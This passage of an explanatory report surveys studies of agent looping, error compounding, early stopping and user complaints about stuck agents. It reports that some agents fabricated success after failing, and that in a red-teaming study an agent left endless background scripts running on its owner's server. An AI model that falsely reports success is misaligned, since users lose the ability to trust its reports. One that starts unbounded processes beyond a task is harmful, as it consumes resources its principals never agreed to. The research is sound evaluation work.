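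The 55.3% needs careful reading because one pair of similar passages appears to be enough for an attempt to count, and E's long attempts contained many pairs. In the example Seah and colleagues print, E was already trying to stop. At turn 71 it wrote that the system was unresponsive to tool calls, followed by the text of a command to give up, and at turn 72 it wrote the same thing again. The command evidently had no effect, so this loop came at least partly from a stop condition that didn't work, as in 2023.

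The environment may have contributed as well. An automated scan found file errors, such as missing or corrupted files, in about half of the Intercode attempts. Internet access also failed in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest tasks. The same scan flagged repetitive actions far more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. Some of these agents may have been stuck like Corin's AutoGPT, which kept trying to download one article, but nobody tested whether working downloads would have ended the loops.

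Greedy decoding can't explain these loops, because the temperature was above zero. Adding more randomness didn't solve the problem either. Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode led model E to send about 142% more distinct tool messages, but its average score fell by 39%.

### Repeats as a share of mistakes and steps

Another measure is how many of an agent's mistakes are repeats. Rahman, Kim and colleagues sorted 6,967 mistakes from coding and terminal tasks into 78 types in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (September 2026). The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2 Instruct, in four scaffolds: OpenHands, SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and Terminus 2. People marked which steps were wrong, and Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned each mistake a type.

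One type of mistake, "repeated same action", means rerunning a failed action without meaningful change. It was one of the two leading types in a family of faulty actions that made up 45.1% of all mistakes. Repeated actions accounted for less than 24% of all mistakes, because they were less common than "flawed strategy", the most frequent type, whose whole family accounted for 24.0%. A more exact share would mean little because two AI judges agreed poorly on individual types, with a kappa of only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

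In the coding and terminal runs, about 9% of the 74,739 steps were mistakes, so repeats of a failed action made up no more than about 2% of all steps. But Rahman and colleagues counted a step as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something, which excludes reading or looking. An agent that ran the same web search ten times, as many did in 2023, might therefore add nothing to the count.

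Repeated actions usually resulted from an earlier mistake. In coding tasks, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. This fits the idea of compounding errors from imitation learning. Memory failures, such as losing track of completed steps, made up only 1.2% of mistakes. Most of these runs were fairly short, averaging about 30 steps, so the result may not apply to agents that work for days.

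Dar's measurements cover the reading and searching that this definition leaves out. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, had four models check 2,737 warnings from a program that scans code for security flaws. The agent had to decide whether each warning was real. All four used the same *ReAct* scaffold, with tools for reading and searching code and a limit of 20 steps. Another model then looked for local mistakes in a sample of 11,760 steps, and Dar's system sorted the likeliest ones into categories. Calls that an agent repeated unchanged, after they had failed or had already returned an answer, came to:

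| Model | Repeated calls per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.4 |

These are lower bounds, since the system categorised only the 5% of sampled steps that looked most like mistakes. Runs averaged about eight steps, so if the repeats were spread evenly, about 2% of Claude's runs and 8% to 9% of the others' would contain one. The share would be lower if repeats came in clusters.

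The last three models differ by only a few steps in the sample, so the differences among them are not meaningful. Claude's lower rate is less likely to be due to chance. It is unclear whether training to act explains it, because DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on math and code, and R1 did about as well as two later Gemini models.

Dar also found that the agents almost never retried a failed call unchanged. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually adjusted the call, and DeepSeek R1 usually switched tools. So most of the remaining repeats were probably of calls that had already worked, whereas the familiar loops of 2023 often involved calls that kept failing.

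### Choosing the right tool once

A model can choose correct tool calls and still fail to stop repeating them. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, is an example. It is a decision model, so it reads a description of the situation and a fixed list of options, then returns a probability for each option rather than writing text.

*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) gave Jev 200 requests, each with two to four documented tools and the option of calling none. Jev chose correctly every time. The researchers then had Jev work through whole tasks on its own, and counted a run as repetitive if Jev took the same action in the same state at least three times. This happened in 44 of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld (30 of those runs failed), 64 of 100 tasks in the MapReader benchmark (61 failed), and 51 of 100 cooking tasks (44 failed).

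Jev doesn't closely resemble agents that reason in text before they act, so its loop rates don't carry over to them. But its results suggest that a model can make single calls perfectly and still loop over a whole task, which makes it less surprising that GPT-3.5-turbo got stuck looking for the soap despite its training in function calls.

### Repetition that exact matching misses

Newer definitions of looping cover more than identical consecutive actions. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has separate categories for highly similar calls that change nothing of substance and for repeated alternation between two calls. It exempts rerunning tests, commands whose output changes over time, and intentional batch work. These exemptions exclude most of the sensible repetition that simpler rules count as loops.

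An agent can also stick with a failing approach while writing a different command each time. Vaughan (2026) summarises a study called *Failure as a Process*, which examined coding agents based on seven frontier models in three scaffolds. It looked at what agents did after "lock-in", the point from which a run could no longer recover:

| Behavior after lock-in | Share of runs | Share of wasted steps | Median further steps |
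|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Ran pointless checks | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Fabricated success | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The other 18% stopped promptly. Only a minority of agents repeated an approach, but each wasted many steps. Agents that kept repairing the wrong problem wasted even more. A program that looks for matching actions would miss these runs, and the usual counting rules don't class them as loops, but a user waiting for the task would hardly notice the difference. These figures cover only runs that were already lost, so none of them is a loop rate for all runs.

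Exact repeats also come back when the scaffold shortens the history, as *DeLoop* found even with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some scaffolds hide loops by cutting them off. In *SkillGate* (2026), which trains agents to choose among sets of written skills, the scaffold stops an agent that keeps repeating a tool call. The researchers applied the same threshold to the frontier models they tested for comparison, but had the detector read more of each call's arguments so that it wouldn't mistake legitimate calls that began the same way for a loop. They evidently still thought the detector worth having for strong models, but the success rates don't show how often it triggered.

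### Loops between agents and in the background

When agents can message each other or start programs that keep running, a loop can continue outside any one agent's action history. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied such a setting in *Agents of Chaos*. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break agents that had their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. The scaffold was OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives agents lasting memory and lets them schedule tasks. The two agents in the looping experiments, Ash and Flux, ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model.

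Shapira and colleagues tried four ways of producing a real loop after a false alarm gave them the idea. Two agents had seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more.

A researcher first asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one recent change, waited about three minutes, declared the files stable and stopped. The researcher then set a trap by asking Ash to record the time of each check in the same file it was monitoring, so that every check would produce a change. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash listed wasted resources among the likely problems but left both scripts running.

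The counting rules might not find a loop in Ash's actions, because the model wrote the scripts once and ordinary software did the repeating. Ash would look efficient in a recorded run, even though it had left two endless processes on its owner's server.

In another attempt, the researcher had Ash and Flux compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation. Finally, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

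The nine-day exchange is better evidence of a missing stop condition than of a model that can't stop repeating itself. The agents were following an instruction with no end point, and they produced something new along the way, including a protocol for coordinating with each other. The exchange used only about a fortieth of the budget that Seah and colleagues allowed for a single attempt at a security task. In another case of a one-off request becoming a permanent process, Flux scheduled a task to check indefinitely for messages from Ash.

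In the same study, an agent named Ash tried to stop replying but couldn't, because its scaffold gave it no way to ignore incoming messages. After a researcher pressed it to leave the server, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it kept replying whenever someone new addressed it.

### Stopping too early

An agent can also avoid loops by giving up, and model F often did. So did o1 in METR's earlier sample, where it abandoned half of the tasks it failed. The OpenClaw agents seldom used their scheduled tasks to pursue a goal unsupervised, and they readily asked people for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. Bugs in the scheduling software may partly explain this.

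Rahman and colleagues classified 189 of 6,967 mistakes as problems with ending a run, such as declaring a task done too soon, giving up or failing to stop. These problems may affect more runs than that small share suggests, because an agent can end a run only once but can make dozens of faulty calls along the way. If each of the 189 occurred in a different run, about one in six of the 1,088 coding and terminal runs that contained any mistake had a problem with how it ended.

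A low loop rate is therefore hard to interpret without a count of abandoned tasks. Users may still prefer an agent that quits to one that loops, since reporting failure after ten steps costs less than repeating the same actions until the budget runs out. They have less reason to prefer it if the agent falsely reports success, as happened in 15% of the lost runs in Vaughan's summary.

### User reports and the newest models

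People who use commercial agents still complain about loops in much the same words as in 2023. On the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, one user posted under the title *Unrecoverable agent model looping detected* that the problem occurred with every model, especially when the editor chose the model automatically. Another user noticed it after cancelling several terminal commands in a row. A third recommended adding an instruction telling the agent not to repeat itself.

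In *Workspace Agent stuck in a loop*, a user reports that a ChatGPT agent running on GPT-5.5 gave the same reply to every message until they reset the conversation. The nonprofit's agent got stuck in much the same way in 2023.

These reports show that loops occur, but not how often, since people rarely post about runs that went well. They also don't reliably show that the model was at fault. In *Antigravity agent goes into infinite loop repeatedly*, a thread about Google's coding agent, one user says the agent wrote plans but never code, whichever model they picked. A problem that persists across every model is more likely to come from the surrounding software. Another user, whose agent was stuck on "working", posted a log with a network error.

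None of the 2026 loop counts described here covers the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules a player has to work out by acting, provides some indirect evidence about GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. It could hardly have done so if it had looped for long. But the comparison covers only levels that the model completed, and loops are most common in runs that fail.

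### What a failure from 2023 is worth

People still cite tests of the first agents as evidence of what language models can't do. The best known is by ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Megan Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents from the models of the time and gave them 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to new obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers warned that these results could not rule out that agents would succeed in the near future, and they expected that fine-tuning even the existing models could produce much more competent agents.

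The reason a failed run ended matters for how long such a result stays informative. Suppose an agent fails a task ten times, and in eight of those runs it gets stuck repeating a search before it reaches the difficult part. Only two runs have tested the difficult part at all. An agent with an even chance of getting through it would still fail both of those runs a quarter of the time:

```
two real tests, both failed:    0.5^2   =  25%
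ten real tests, all failed:     0.5^10  =  0.1%
```

Only two of the ten failures count as evidence that the agent lacks the ability. A loop stopped the other eight, and loops can disappear quickly. Preference training removed most of Qwen3-8B's loops without making the model any larger, so a later model may get past the loop long before gains in reasoning would lead anyone to expect it.

The agent might still have failed without the loop. Qwen3-8B solved hardly any more tasks after that training, although the larger Qwen3 models did improve. Agents also loop more on problems that are too hard for them, so the eight stuck runs may be a little evidence that the tasks were too difficult. A failure caused by looping is therefore only weak evidence about whether a later model will fail or whether the earlier one was close to succeeding.

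Failures that didn't come from repeated actions remain more informative. If a model reached the hard step and got it wrong, the run did test that model's ability, though not its successors'. METR's labels for failed runs separated repeated actions from errors of math or reasoning. Anyone who still has the recorded runs from a 2023 test can sort them the same way before relying on the score.
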